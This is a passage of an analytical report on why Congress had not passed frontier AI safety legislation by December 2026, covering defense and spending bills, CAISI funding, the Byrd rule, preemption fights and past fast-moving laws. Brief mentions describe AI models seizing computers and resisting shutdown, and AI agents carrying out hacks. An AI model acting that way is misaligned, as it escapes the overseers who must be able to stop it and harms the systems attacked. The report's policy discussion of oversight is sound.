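Comparing the AI bills with water bills is somewhat unfair, because Congress has decades of experience with water bills and their sponsors mostly argue about which projects to include. Members writing the first federal rules for frontier models have to choose a regulator, a standard and a set of penalties before they can argue about details. More time in 2026 could have helped them, but only if it had come well before December.

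### The bill's status on 8 December 2026

By the night of 8 December, neither chamber had voted on the compromise. The House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, and the House could vote on it that week. House members were due to vote separately on the Chinese vehicle ban.

House and Senate leaders disagreed over how to pass the defense bill. Thune wanted to combine it with a temporary spending law and other year-end legislation. He had said on 3 December that the defense bill could pass if there was "a legislative vehicle for it to ride on", according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. The Senate was so short of time that the defense bill, which usually carries other proposals, needed to be attached to another bill itself. House Republican leaders preferred to pass government funding on its own first. They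 had told senators they might take up a package with the defense and farm bills the following week, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026).

In 2025 the president signed the defense bill 11 days after its text was published. At the same pace, the fiscal 2027 bill would become law on 19 December 2026, a day after the Senate's target date for leaving Washington. If the Senate put the text into a larger package, the House would have to vote on that package too, and some House Republicans had already said they would oppose it.

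## Spending bills and budget reconciliation

Thune wanted to join the defense bill to a spending law because Congress can't easily avoid passing one. Without one, most federal agencies would run out of money at midnight on Friday 11 December 2026. Like the defense bill, a spending law can carry an AI provision. It can also strengthen or weaken federal AI testing without placing any new duty on companies. A reconciliation bill, another kind of budget bill, needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans used one in 2025 to try to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

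### Appropriations bills and stopgaps

Congress funds most of the day-to-day work of federal agencies through twelve annual appropriations bills. Each covers a group of departments for one fiscal year, which starts on 1 October. The Commerce, Justice, Science bill funds NIST, including CAISI. Agencies without an appropriation must stop most of their work. Congress rarely finishes all twelve bills in time, so it usually passes a continuing resolution, or stopgap, which funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level until a set date.

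By 17 July 2026 the House Appropriations Committee had approved all twelve spending bills for fiscal 2027 and the House had passed three, according to the committee's *Committee Takes Proactive Step to Prevent Partisan Shutdown, Protect Full-Year Funding Process* (2026). The Senate was further behind. Its bill to fund CAISI's department, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft "in preparation for markup" on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

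Leaders attach other bills to a stopgap funding bill because few members will risk a shutdown to defeat a rider. The law that ended a 42-day funding lapse in November 2025 also contained three full-year appropriations bills and various unrelated extensions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). One of the three bills outlawed most intoxicating hemp products, starting a year later. Rand Paul, whose state of Kentucky grows hemp, tried to remove the ban, but the Senate voted 76 to 24 to set aside his amendment. He had needed a majority to remove that rider, but ten months later he blocked John Kennedy's kill switch bill alone by objecting to a request for unanimous consent.

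### The House stopgap of December 2026

On 8 December 2026, Representative Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, released a new stopgap with the committee's senior Democrat, Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut. *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (Cole, 2026) has nine divisions and would extend funding from 11 December to 19 March 2027.

| Division | Subject |
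|---|---|
| A | Stopgap funding to 19 March 2027 |
| B | Full-year funding for Congress itself |
| C | Full-year funding for military construction and veterans' programs |
| D | Public health programs, human services and Medicare |
| E | "Other Matters" |
| F | Extension of surface transportation programs |
| G | Charlotte Woodward Organ Transplant Discrimination Prevention Act |
| H | Extension of veterans' health, benefit and housing programs |
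| I | "Miscellaneous" |

No division has artificial intelligence in its title but, as in the defense bill, a short AI provision could be in Division E or I.

Division G shows that a stopgap can carry rules for private organizations. It would bar hospitals and transplant centers from refusing someone an organ transplant solely because of a disability, an idea with support in both parties. Smith (2026) reported in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* that the bill's leaders planned to pass it on 9 December under suspension of the rules, which takes a two-thirds vote. Everything in the text therefore needed support from both parties. An AI provision that led more than a third of voting members to oppose the bill would have defeated it and caused the shutdown it was meant to prevent.

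Thune's larger package was more open to additions. On 8 December he told reporters he had filed "a shell", a placeholder bill whose text would come later, according to ABC News' *Republicans remain at odds over how to fund the government* (2026). He planned to include extra defense money and the foreign surveillance law alongside the stopgap and the defense and farm bills, according to Inquisitr's *House Republicans unveil stopgap to avert shutdown* (2026). Apart from the chip controls in the defense bill, none of these has much to do with AI.

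If the House date became law, the next funding deadline would come 75 days into the new Congress. Members with finished AI legislation could then attach it to another must-pass bill.

### What Congress can do with money alone

An appropriations bill can fund a particular task, such as evaluating a new model, or require an agency to report on it. It can also bar an agency from spending money on an activity, which often stops it as effectively as a law against the activity would.

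Congress used this last power in the stopgap that ran to 11 December, to block a rule on federal grants. The White House budget office had proposed the rule, which critics said would let political appointees control who received grants. Senate negotiators included the block in their August text, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026), and Cole's bill would keep it in place until 19 March. Congress could use the same method to bar federal agencies from buying any frontier model that CAISI had not tested. Companies that wanted government contracts would then have a reason to cooperate with testing. But a company that sold only to private customers could ignore the provision, which would expire with the spending bill unless Congress renewed it.

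House rules encourage this approach because they generally prohibit new policy in a regular appropriations bill but allow limits on how agencies use the money. The prohibition doesn't apply to stopgap funding bills, and the House can waive it for other bills.

Congress can also weaken an AI program without voting against it, because a stopgap normally bars agencies from starting new activities. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists this bar among the standard provisions. If the FRONTIER Act had become law in December 2026, its new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have needed an exception in the stopgap, or money from elsewhere, to set up an office before 19 March.

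An appropriation also does not guarantee that an administration will spend the money. A president can wait until late in the fiscal year to ask Congress to cancel funds, so that they expire before Congress responds. This tactic is known as a pocket rescission. Senator Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, complained in August 2026 that the Senate's stopgap did not restrict it. An administration that disliked CAISI's findings could therefore try to withhold the center's budget.

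### CAISI's budget

President Trump proposed cutting NIST's budget by 54 percent in fiscal 2027, from $1,847 million to $854 million, but nearly tripling CAISI's. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, puts the request for CAISI at $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, including the national security threats they pose. Another $5 million would fund research and published evaluations of frontier models. The request would also fund 34 new AI positions at NIST.

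| Proposal or law | Amount for CAISI |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| H.R. 9363, as approved in committee | $20 million a year authorized |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million a year authorized |

H.R. 9363, the House bill to put CAISI into law, would authorize $7 million a year less than the president had requested for 2027. An authorization signals to appropriators how large a program Congress intends. The Science Committee chose to settle the figure later, which left CAISI's supporters with a weaker case for funding than the president's request had given them.

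The fiscal 2026 figure comes from an explanatory statement that accompanied the appropriations law. Federal Budget IQ quotes it as giving NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have spent much less on CAISI and still complied. To protect CAISI's budget, members would need to set a minimum for it too.

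Congress had not settled the 2027 amount by 8 December. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would give NIST's research account $1 billion but has no separate line for CAISI in its NIST paragraphs. Local projects chosen by members would take $275 million of that. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the remainder at $725 million, compared with about $844 million on the same basis in 2026. Under the House bill, a larger CAISI would therefore have to compete with NIST's other laboratories for less money than in 2026.

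The bill would give $450 million to the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The Senate's version would give it less, $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Enforcement of the chip controls in the defense compromise would depend on that bureau's staff.

During the 170 days of delay, from 1 October 2026 to 19 March 2027, CAISI would have about $4.7 million to spend at $10 million a year, compared with $12.6 million at the rate the president requested. The slow budget process, rather than a fight over AI, held up this increase, a modest AI safety measure. The White House, the House Science Committee's chair and the sponsor of the committee's CAISI bill all wanted more money for CAISI, but the increase was waiting for a bill that also funds the FBI, NASA and the census.

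### How reconciliation works

Reconciliation is a procedure for changing taxes and spending through a bill that opponents can't filibuster. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which requires named committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The committees write the changes, and the budget committee combines them into one bill. Senate debate on that bill is limited to 20 hours, so the majority doesn't need 60 votes to end it. Senators can then offer as many amendments as they like, often through the night, before the final vote.

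The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, limits what a majority can pass through reconciliation. A provision breaks the rule if it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or if its budget effect is "merely incidental" to a non-budgetary policy change. It also breaks the rule if it falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote it, changes Social Security, or raises deficits in years after those the bill covers. Any senator can object to such a provision. The presiding officer rules on the objection, normally on the parliamentarian's advice, and a successful objection removes the provision but leaves the rest of the bill. Keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes.

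A provision can break the Byrd rule even if it has a large effect on the budget. In 2021 Democrats tried to include a $15 minimum wage in a reconciliation bill. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, but Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, advised that it broke the rule. The provision would have raised federal spending on some services and lowered it on some benefits, but only as a side effect of regulating what private employers pay.

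### The 2025 attempt to stop state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws into their main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The ban would have applied to laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It made exceptions for laws that removed obstacles to AI, for general laws that treated AI like other technology, and for criminal penalties. The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI.

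The ban included no federal rules to replace the state laws. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models, had not yet become law. If Congress had passed the House text, California and New York could still have enacted them, but could not have enforced their main requirements until 2035.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said that she hadn't known about the AI provision and would have voted against the bill because of it. If she had, the bill would have failed. A provision can pass in a large, fast-moving bill partly because some members vote for the bill without having read the provision.

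#### From a ban to a condition

The House text was clearly at risk under the Byrd rule, which applies in the Senate, because forbidding California to enforce a law neither costs the federal government money nor raises any. Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee was responsible for this part of the Senate bill, therefore rewrote the ban in June as a condition on federal funds. His text added $500 million to a $42.45 billion program that helps states extend broadband. States that took the money would have to suspend their AI laws for ten years.

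MacDonough at first advised that this version could stay. A few days later she asked Cruz to make clear that the condition applied only to the new $500 million and not to the rest of the broadband program. Cruz revised the text, though Maria Cantwell argued that it still put the older money at risk.

Divided equally among 50 states, $42.45 billion comes to about $850 million each, while $500 million comes to $10 million. Few governors could turn down $850 million, but California or New York could easily give up $10 million to keep its AI laws. Cruz had made the provision more acceptable under the Byrd rule by turning it into a spending measure, but narrowing that measure reduced the pressure it put on states.

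#### The vote

Senators could still remove the revised provision by amendment. If every Democrat and both independents voted to remove it, only four Republicans would need to join them. Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn opposed the provision. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that shortened the suspension to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that companies could use this phrase to challenge the laws the exemptions were supposed to protect. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment early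 on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

Fewer senators opposed the provision than voted to remove it. Cruz voted to remove it once he knew he would lose, as did other Republicans who had been ready to accept it. A vote a week earlier might have been close. Even so, the provision failed because too many senators disliked it. It had overcome nearly every procedural obstacle that stopped AI safety bills in 2026: it had a place in a must-pass bill, a committee chair's support and the parliamentarian's approval, and it needed only 50 votes and the vice president's.

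Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to attach preemption to. After the attempt to use the defense bill failed, Trump returned to Cruz's idea in a December 2025 executive order. It told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous.

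### Which parts of an AI safety bill could pass the Byrd rule

The parliamentarian has never advised on a federal licensing or testing system for AI, but earlier decisions suggest how the office would treat the parts of such a system.

Money for CAISI would be the safest part of a reconciliation bill. The 2025 reconciliation law included $2.6 billion for a planned NASA space station near the Moon, and a similar bill could give CAISI $100 million a year for several years, reserved for evaluating frontier models. Late appropriations bills and stopgaps would then affect CAISI less. The budget resolution would have to give the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles NIST, room for this spending.

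A testing mandate would almost certainly fail. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would require developers to take part in Energy Department tests. The department would spend money on the tests, but the mandate's purpose is to control what companies do before they release a model. The budget effect would be incidental, as it was with the minimum wage, and much smaller than in that case.

A licensing fee has a better chance of qualifying than the testing mandate because fees raise money. The 2025 law created fees for asylum applications and some visas, but the government was already processing those. No federal AI license exists, so the same bill would have to create one, and a rule against releasing a model without a license would fail for the same reason as the testing mandate. The fee itself might survive, but there would then be no license to charge for. A fee that only covered the cost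 of issuing licenses would also leave the budget roughly unchanged.

Civil penalties also raise money, and Congress has used reconciliation to change existing ones. The 2025 law cut the penalty for carmakers that miss fuel economy standards to zero but left the standards in place. In 2017, Republicans did the same to the penalty for not having health insurance. FRONTIER's penalties of up to $1 million a day would instead enforce new duties, which the Byrd rule would probably remove. The penalties would also raise nothing from companies that obeyed those duties.

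A tax would be the most promising way to influence companies directly. In 2022 Democrats used reconciliation to put a charge on methane leaks from oil and gas facilities, starting at $900 per metric ton above a set limit. Facilities that met certain environmental rules could avoid it. Congress could similarly tax the computing power used to train frontier models and exempt models that passed an independent evaluation. Because the tax would raise revenue, it would have a better chance than a mandate, although the parliamentarian might object to an exemption that depended on new safety standards. But a company could pay the tax and release an untested model, which a testing mandate would not allow.

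A tax that satisfied the parliamentarian would still need a majority willing to adopt a budget resolution, and in September 2026 Thune lacked that majority even for his own party's priorities.

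## Disagreements that more time would not settle

On 15 September 2026, a week after the AI warnings became public, Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have "a critical mass of support". Neither party had settled on a plan, and some members doubted that Congress needed to act at all. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map", even within their own parties. If these reports were right, the calendar was not the main obstacle, and a few extra weeks would mostly have produced more negotiation rather than a vote on a finished bill.

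The table shows where six people whose support mattered stood in late 2026.

| Person | New federal duties on developers | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Opposed | Wanted Congress to override them |
| Speaker Johnson | Companies should regulate themselves | Backed overriding them in 2025 |
| Ted Cruz | A law on catastrophic risk, with limits on agencies' power | Any federal law must deal with them |
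| Maria Cantwell | Strong standards with independent testing | Opposed overriding them with a weak federal standard |
| Josh Hawley | Mandatory testing before release | Opposed overriding them in 2025 |
| Lori Trahan | Safety frameworks and independent assessors | Preempted in three areas in July; stronger laws survive in December |

### State laws

Preemption had divided Congress for more than a year before the September warnings. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025, and negotiators left it out of the defense bill that December.

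Many Republicans and developers want Congress to preempt state AI laws because a company trains one model and sells it in every state. The strictest state can therefore set the rules for the whole country, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. State laws can also impose overlapping duties. A developer that loses control of a model generally has 15 days to report the incident under California's SB-53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. It can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline, so two similar laws add little to the burden of one. The burden would be much heavier if one state required what another prohibited, or if dozens of states each demanded their own audit.

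States were writing more AI laws six months after Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But most of this activity had little to do with catastrophic risk. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that legislatures were concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions. H.R. 9925, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would leave most of those laws in place.

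Opponents of preemption point out that some states have acted and Congress has not. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier models called recent hacking by AI agents a "warning shot". If Congress replaced such laws with weaker duties, the public would have less protection, and only another act of Congress could restore it.

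Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, so Cruz could in principle offer her a strong standard in return for overriding state laws. The Senate draft he was negotiating with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar outlined such a trade. It would have overridden state laws and let the government block unsafe models. But a standard strong enough for Cantwell would probably give an agency the kind of power that Cruz disliked in Mark Warner's bill, and Trump and Johnson did not want new rules at all. A weaker standard might keep more Republican votes but would lose Democratic ones, which the bill needed to end a filibuster.

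Trahan ran into the same problem in the House. A safety group complained that her June draft with Jay Obernolte did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while some Democrats opposed its clause preempting state laws. By December she had dropped preemption of stronger state laws, but Obernolte had not signed on to the new version. Lack of time is unlikely to be the reason, since they had six months to work on it.

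### Trump's opposition and the veto

On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. He expected AI and data centers to do more for the economy than oil or the internet, and said China would do nothing to hinder AI.

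He was right that the government already has some power. The Commerce Department had used export law against Anthropic, and Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, based partly on a California computer fraud law. But prosecutions and lawsuits usually come after the harm, and Congress did not write export law to judge whether a model is safe. Trump's suspicion of the companies' motives is also reasonable, because large developers can benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. That concern is weaker for FRONTIER, though, because the bill's heaviest duties apply only to the largest companies.

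A president's opposition also raises the number of votes a bill needs. In early 2026, a bill backed by every Democrat and both independents needed 13 Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would have taken 20 Republican senators and 75 House Republicans, if every member voted.

Democrats' victories in November reduced the number of Republican votes they would need to override a veto in the next Congress. By 10 November they had won 254 House seats and 54 Senate seats, with a few races undecided, according to *The new battle for Congress* (Lotz, 2026). On those figures, they would still need 36 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators.

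Trump's record suggests that those votes would be hard to find. In the first veto of his second term, he blocked a bill to help finish a Colorado water pipeline, although a Republican ally had sponsored it and Congress had passed it unanimously (Crerar, 2025, *Trump issues first veto of second term, blocks Colorado water pipeline*). In January 2026 most House Republicans voted to sustain the veto, so support for the bill didn't guarantee support for an override. Congress did override Trump's veto of the defense bill in January 2021, but it had passed a defense bill every year for decades.

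A veto of an AI bill was likely but not certain. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, a threat against Democratic legislation in general. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thought Trump might have to reconsider on AI because it was one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Trump could also let a bill become law without his signature. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the veto as a chance to pass light rules that both sides can accept. But Lotz notes that a veto of a popular measure could help Democrats in the 2028 campaign. If Trump wanted to block a bill and Democrats wanted to campaign on the veto, neither would have much reason to compromise.

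### Johnson's case for self-regulation

Johnson argued that AI companies could slow down by themselves if they thought it necessary, saying on 15 September that "they don't need the government to tell them". He opposed a moratorium because the United States would "lose our edge to China". A US law would not bind Chinese developers, and if the more cautious country falls behind, the less cautious one ends up with the most powerful systems.

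This is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar ban and its indefinite pause, but a weaker one to bills that would only delay a release. Warner's bill would give examiners a model 45 days before release, which is about a quarter of a six-month lead over China but only about 4% of a three-year lead. Some safety rules would also help in a race. FRONTIER would make large developers explain how they protect their models' weights from theft, which could suddenly erase a lead.

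Some evidence supports self-regulation. Developers know their own systems best, and they have reason to avoid another incident like the Hugging Face attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". But Duball also relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about model security months before the attack, and that the company ignored them. Executives had wanted faster testing. A company under pressure to release quickly may know about a danger and still not act on it.

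Johnson also made an argument that applies to any detailed statute. He said that AI had advanced so quickly that the work of a House task force led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, which reported in December 2024, was now obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". Congress could help keep a law from going out of date by setting general duties and letting an agency update the details, as FRONTIER and the AI Kill Switch Act would do to some extent. But many Republicans distrust broad grants of power to agencies.

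Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the September recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but the House left anyway.

### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules doubt that a company can slow down alone. A developer that spends two more months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer a slower pace. A law that applies to every large developer removes that disadvantage. It also covers companies that have made no safety promises, and it applies regardless of who runs a company or how badly the company needs money that year.

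Hawley and Richard Blumenthal argue for mandatory testing on national security grounds. They say the government needs to know whether a model can help someone attack computer networks or build a weapon before that person can use it. Trahan adds an argument about openness, saying in September that her bill would put AI safety work in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus."

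These supporters had not agreed on a text either. The Hawley–Blumenthal, Trahan and Lieu bills each gave the main role to a different department. Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thought policymakers should focus on mandatory monitoring instead of kill switches, because models could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down.

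More time could have helped with much of this, because Energy Department tests, outside assessors and a shutdown order are compatible, and a committee could have combined them in one bill. But by mid-September, Congress had barely begun to merge the existing proposals. Solender reported that two House members were then founding a caucus that planned to start work on a federal framework.

### What the White House did without Congress

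Although Trump opposed a statute, his administration was already intervening in the release of AI models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October an analysis by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the combined effect of these measures as a licensing system in practice.

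White House officials discussed the framework on 4 August with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta but had no plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority and allow outside evaluations. An independent committee of each company's board would review reports on these controls. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The same day he issued an executive order on "super intelligence", and Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House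 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Executive action can weaken the demand for a law. The White House can tell a worried senator that the government already sees new models before release and has shown it can stop one. Members who would rather not vote on AI can say they want to see how the accord works first. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who rejected Trump's "hoax" description, wanted companies to work out their own rules before Congress put some of them into law. The accord allows for this in the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

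The same measures can also create demand for legislation. A company that loses its best product for 19 days under export law has reason to prefer a statute with a hearing, a time limit and a written standard. Members of Congress can't judge whether the voluntary framework is adequate if they haven't seen it. A coalition asked for its release in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The coalition argued that lawmakers needed full access while they worked "to codify guardrails on frontier AI".

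Hawley wanted to put the informal testing into law so that it would last, and recent history supports him. President Joe Biden issued an executive order in 2023 that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government, and Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. The 2026 framework and accord could end just as easily. Amazon isn't among the six companies that Duball lists as signatories, although Jeff Bezos attended the September lunch, and any developer founded next year would not be a signatory either.

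Tillis reasonably replies that Congress might write poor tests into law if it acted before anyone knew which tests worked. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill partly addresses this concern by delaying permanent standards until after the first tests. Experience could settle this disagreement because it is about the order of steps. Trump's view that no new rules are needed leaves much less room for agreement.

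### Laws that moved fast

Some contested bills have passed in much less than a few months, which suggests that the calendar alone does not stop AI bills. The table compares three bills that passed quickly with H.R. 9925. For the 2008 financial rescue, it counts from the day the Treasury sent Congress its proposal, because Congress passed the rescue in an older bill on mental health insurance. Counting from that bill's introduction in March 2007 would give 574 days.

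| Measure | Start | Signed | Days | Leaders' support | Vehicle | Dated emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 | President and both parties' leaders | Mental health bill | Yes |
| TikTok divestiture law | 5 March 2024 | 24 April 2024 | 50 | President and Speaker | Foreign aid package | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 16 January 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 123 | President and leaders of both chambers | None needed | No |
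| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 23 July 2026 | Not signed by 8 December 2026 | 138 so far | President and Speaker opposed new rules | None | No |

The House rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008 by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 778 points that day. Senators then added tax breaks and raised the limit on deposit insurance, and the House passed the new version four days after the defeat, 263 to 171. Many members who had objected on principle to rescuing banks changed their votes, so disagreement doesn't have to be permanent. But they changed their minds because the losses were visible and growing, and because the new version included some concessions. The AI warnings of 2026 came with no comparable daily measure of harm.

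The TikTok law is a closer comparison because it regulated a powerful technology company on national security grounds. It required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. The sponsors worked out the text privately with the Biden administration before introducing it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and the House passed it within another week. Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted ByteDance to have longer to sell. House leaders gave the company up to a year and put the revised text into a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which the Senate passed 79 to 18.

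Johnson was already Speaker when Congress passed the TikTok law, and competition with China was then an argument for regulation. He has since used it as an argument against regulating American developers. Passing a law also doesn't guarantee its enforcement. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law in 2025, and he could do the same with an AI law that passed over his objection.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is an example of a bill that failed because of the calendar. The Senate passed an earlier version by unanimous consent in December 2024, and leaders put it into a year-end spending package. That package collapsed, and the bill expired a few weeks later. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, with the support of the president and his wife, Melania. The missed deadline had delayed the bill by about five months. Cruz and Klobuchar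 had an agreed text and hardly any opponents, unlike the sponsors of the main AI safety bills.

H.R. 9925 had already been pending for 15 days longer than the TAKE IT DOWN Act needed. The September warnings came 117 days before the end of the Congress, so even later proposals had more than twice as long as the TikTok law took. The election recess makes this comparison somewhat unfair, but Congress could have passed a bill on that schedule if its leaders had agreed on one.

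Solender adds that crises often bring the two parties together. One of his examples is the 2022 gun safety law, which the president signed 32 days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The negotiators left out a ban on assault weapons and other measures that too few Republicans would accept. The crisis gave them a reason to settle for a narrow bill, but the parties still disagreed about broader gun control.

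#### A popular bill that failed

These laws all passed, so they can't show how often bills with similar advantages fail. A fair comparison has to include bills such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn first introduced in February 2022. It would give online platforms a duty of care toward children, much as the Senate's AI draft would give developers one for catastrophic risks. Parents whose children had died campaigned for it, and the Senate passed it 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024 as part of a larger bill.

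The House then had 157 days before that Congress ended, longer than the TAKE IT DOWN Act took from introduction to signature. A House committee approved an amended version in September, but Johnson, who said he supported the bill's aim, had concerns about free speech, and the House never voted on it. The sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. In September 2026, ABC News carried an Associated Press article that still gave it as an example of a bipartisan technology bill that had "repeatedly stalled".

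## The session after the election and the restart in January 2027

The 118th Congress had an unusually busy final month, enacting half of its laws after 3 December 2024, but it did not enact the Kids Online Safety Act, which 91 senators had voted for. The bill expired on 3 January 2025. The lame-duck session of 2026 followed an election that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. By 8 December, the session had not produced a law on the safety of frontier models, and members were already writing bills for the 120th Congress.

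### Why these sessions speed up or stall

Much of the rush comes from the January deadline, because sponsors who would have to start over in the new year accept changes in December that they would have refused in June. Members who are retiring or have lost their seats can cast an unpopular vote without facing voters again, and some want to finish a bill they have worked on for years. Leaders also combine finished bills into large packages, which saves floor time.

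The government numbers laws in the order they are enacted, so the number of a year-end act can be used to count the laws that came after it. The table starts its counts with the main spending act of December 2020 and the defense acts of December 2022 and December 2024.

| Congress | Counting from | Laws from then to the end | Share of the Congress's laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th | 27 December 2020 | 85 | 25% |
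| 117th | 23 December 2022 | 100 | 28% |
| 118th | 23 December 2024 | 116 | 42% |

Many of these laws were minor, such as one from December 2024 that made the bald eagle the national bird. But a lame-duck session also produced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a significant law that coordinates federal AI research. It took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of the defense bill that Congress passed over President Trump's veto.

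Bills can also stall in the same kind of session when a party expects better terms in January. After Republicans won the House in November 2010, the outgoing Democratic Congress extended expiring tax cuts and repealed the ban on openly gay troops. But it could not pass a $1.1 trillion spending bill, because Republican senators withdrew their support in mid-December. Congress instead passed a stopgap that funded the government until March 2011, when the new House majority could demand cuts.

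After the 2026 election, Democrats were about to gain every committee chair. They could write a stronger AI bill if they waited until January, but Trump would still be president and could veto it. Republicans who wanted to override state AI laws had reason to act sooner, because they were about to lose their best chance to put preemption into a bill.

### December 2024

Two of the bills that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024 had still not received a vote that autumn. The Thune–Klobuchar accountability bill would have required companies to certify that their riskiest AI systems met federal standards. The other bill would have given the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, a basis in law. In October, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies and groups asked congressional leaders to pass a bill on the institute by the end of the year.

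After Republicans won the Senate and the White House in the election, they had little reason to make the institute permanent a few weeks before they could decide its future themselves. They had also promised in their platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which the institute was helping to carry out. Congress left the institute out of the defense bill that December.

The other vehicle was a 1,547-page spending package, which leaders released on 17 December. It included the TAKE IT DOWN Act and limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Elon Musk attacked the package online the next day, and Trump, then president-elect, came out against it. The House rejected a shorter version on 19 December and passed a third version, which contained neither AI measure, on 20 December.

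The TAKE IT DOWN Act had to wait until 2025 because the package collapsed. The accountability bill was not in the package, and the lack of time in December 2024 was at most a small part of why it failed to pass. Its lead sponsor, John Thune, became majority leader in January 2025 and could then have given it floor time, but two years later he was still negotiating a successor.

#### A bill with 15 days to live

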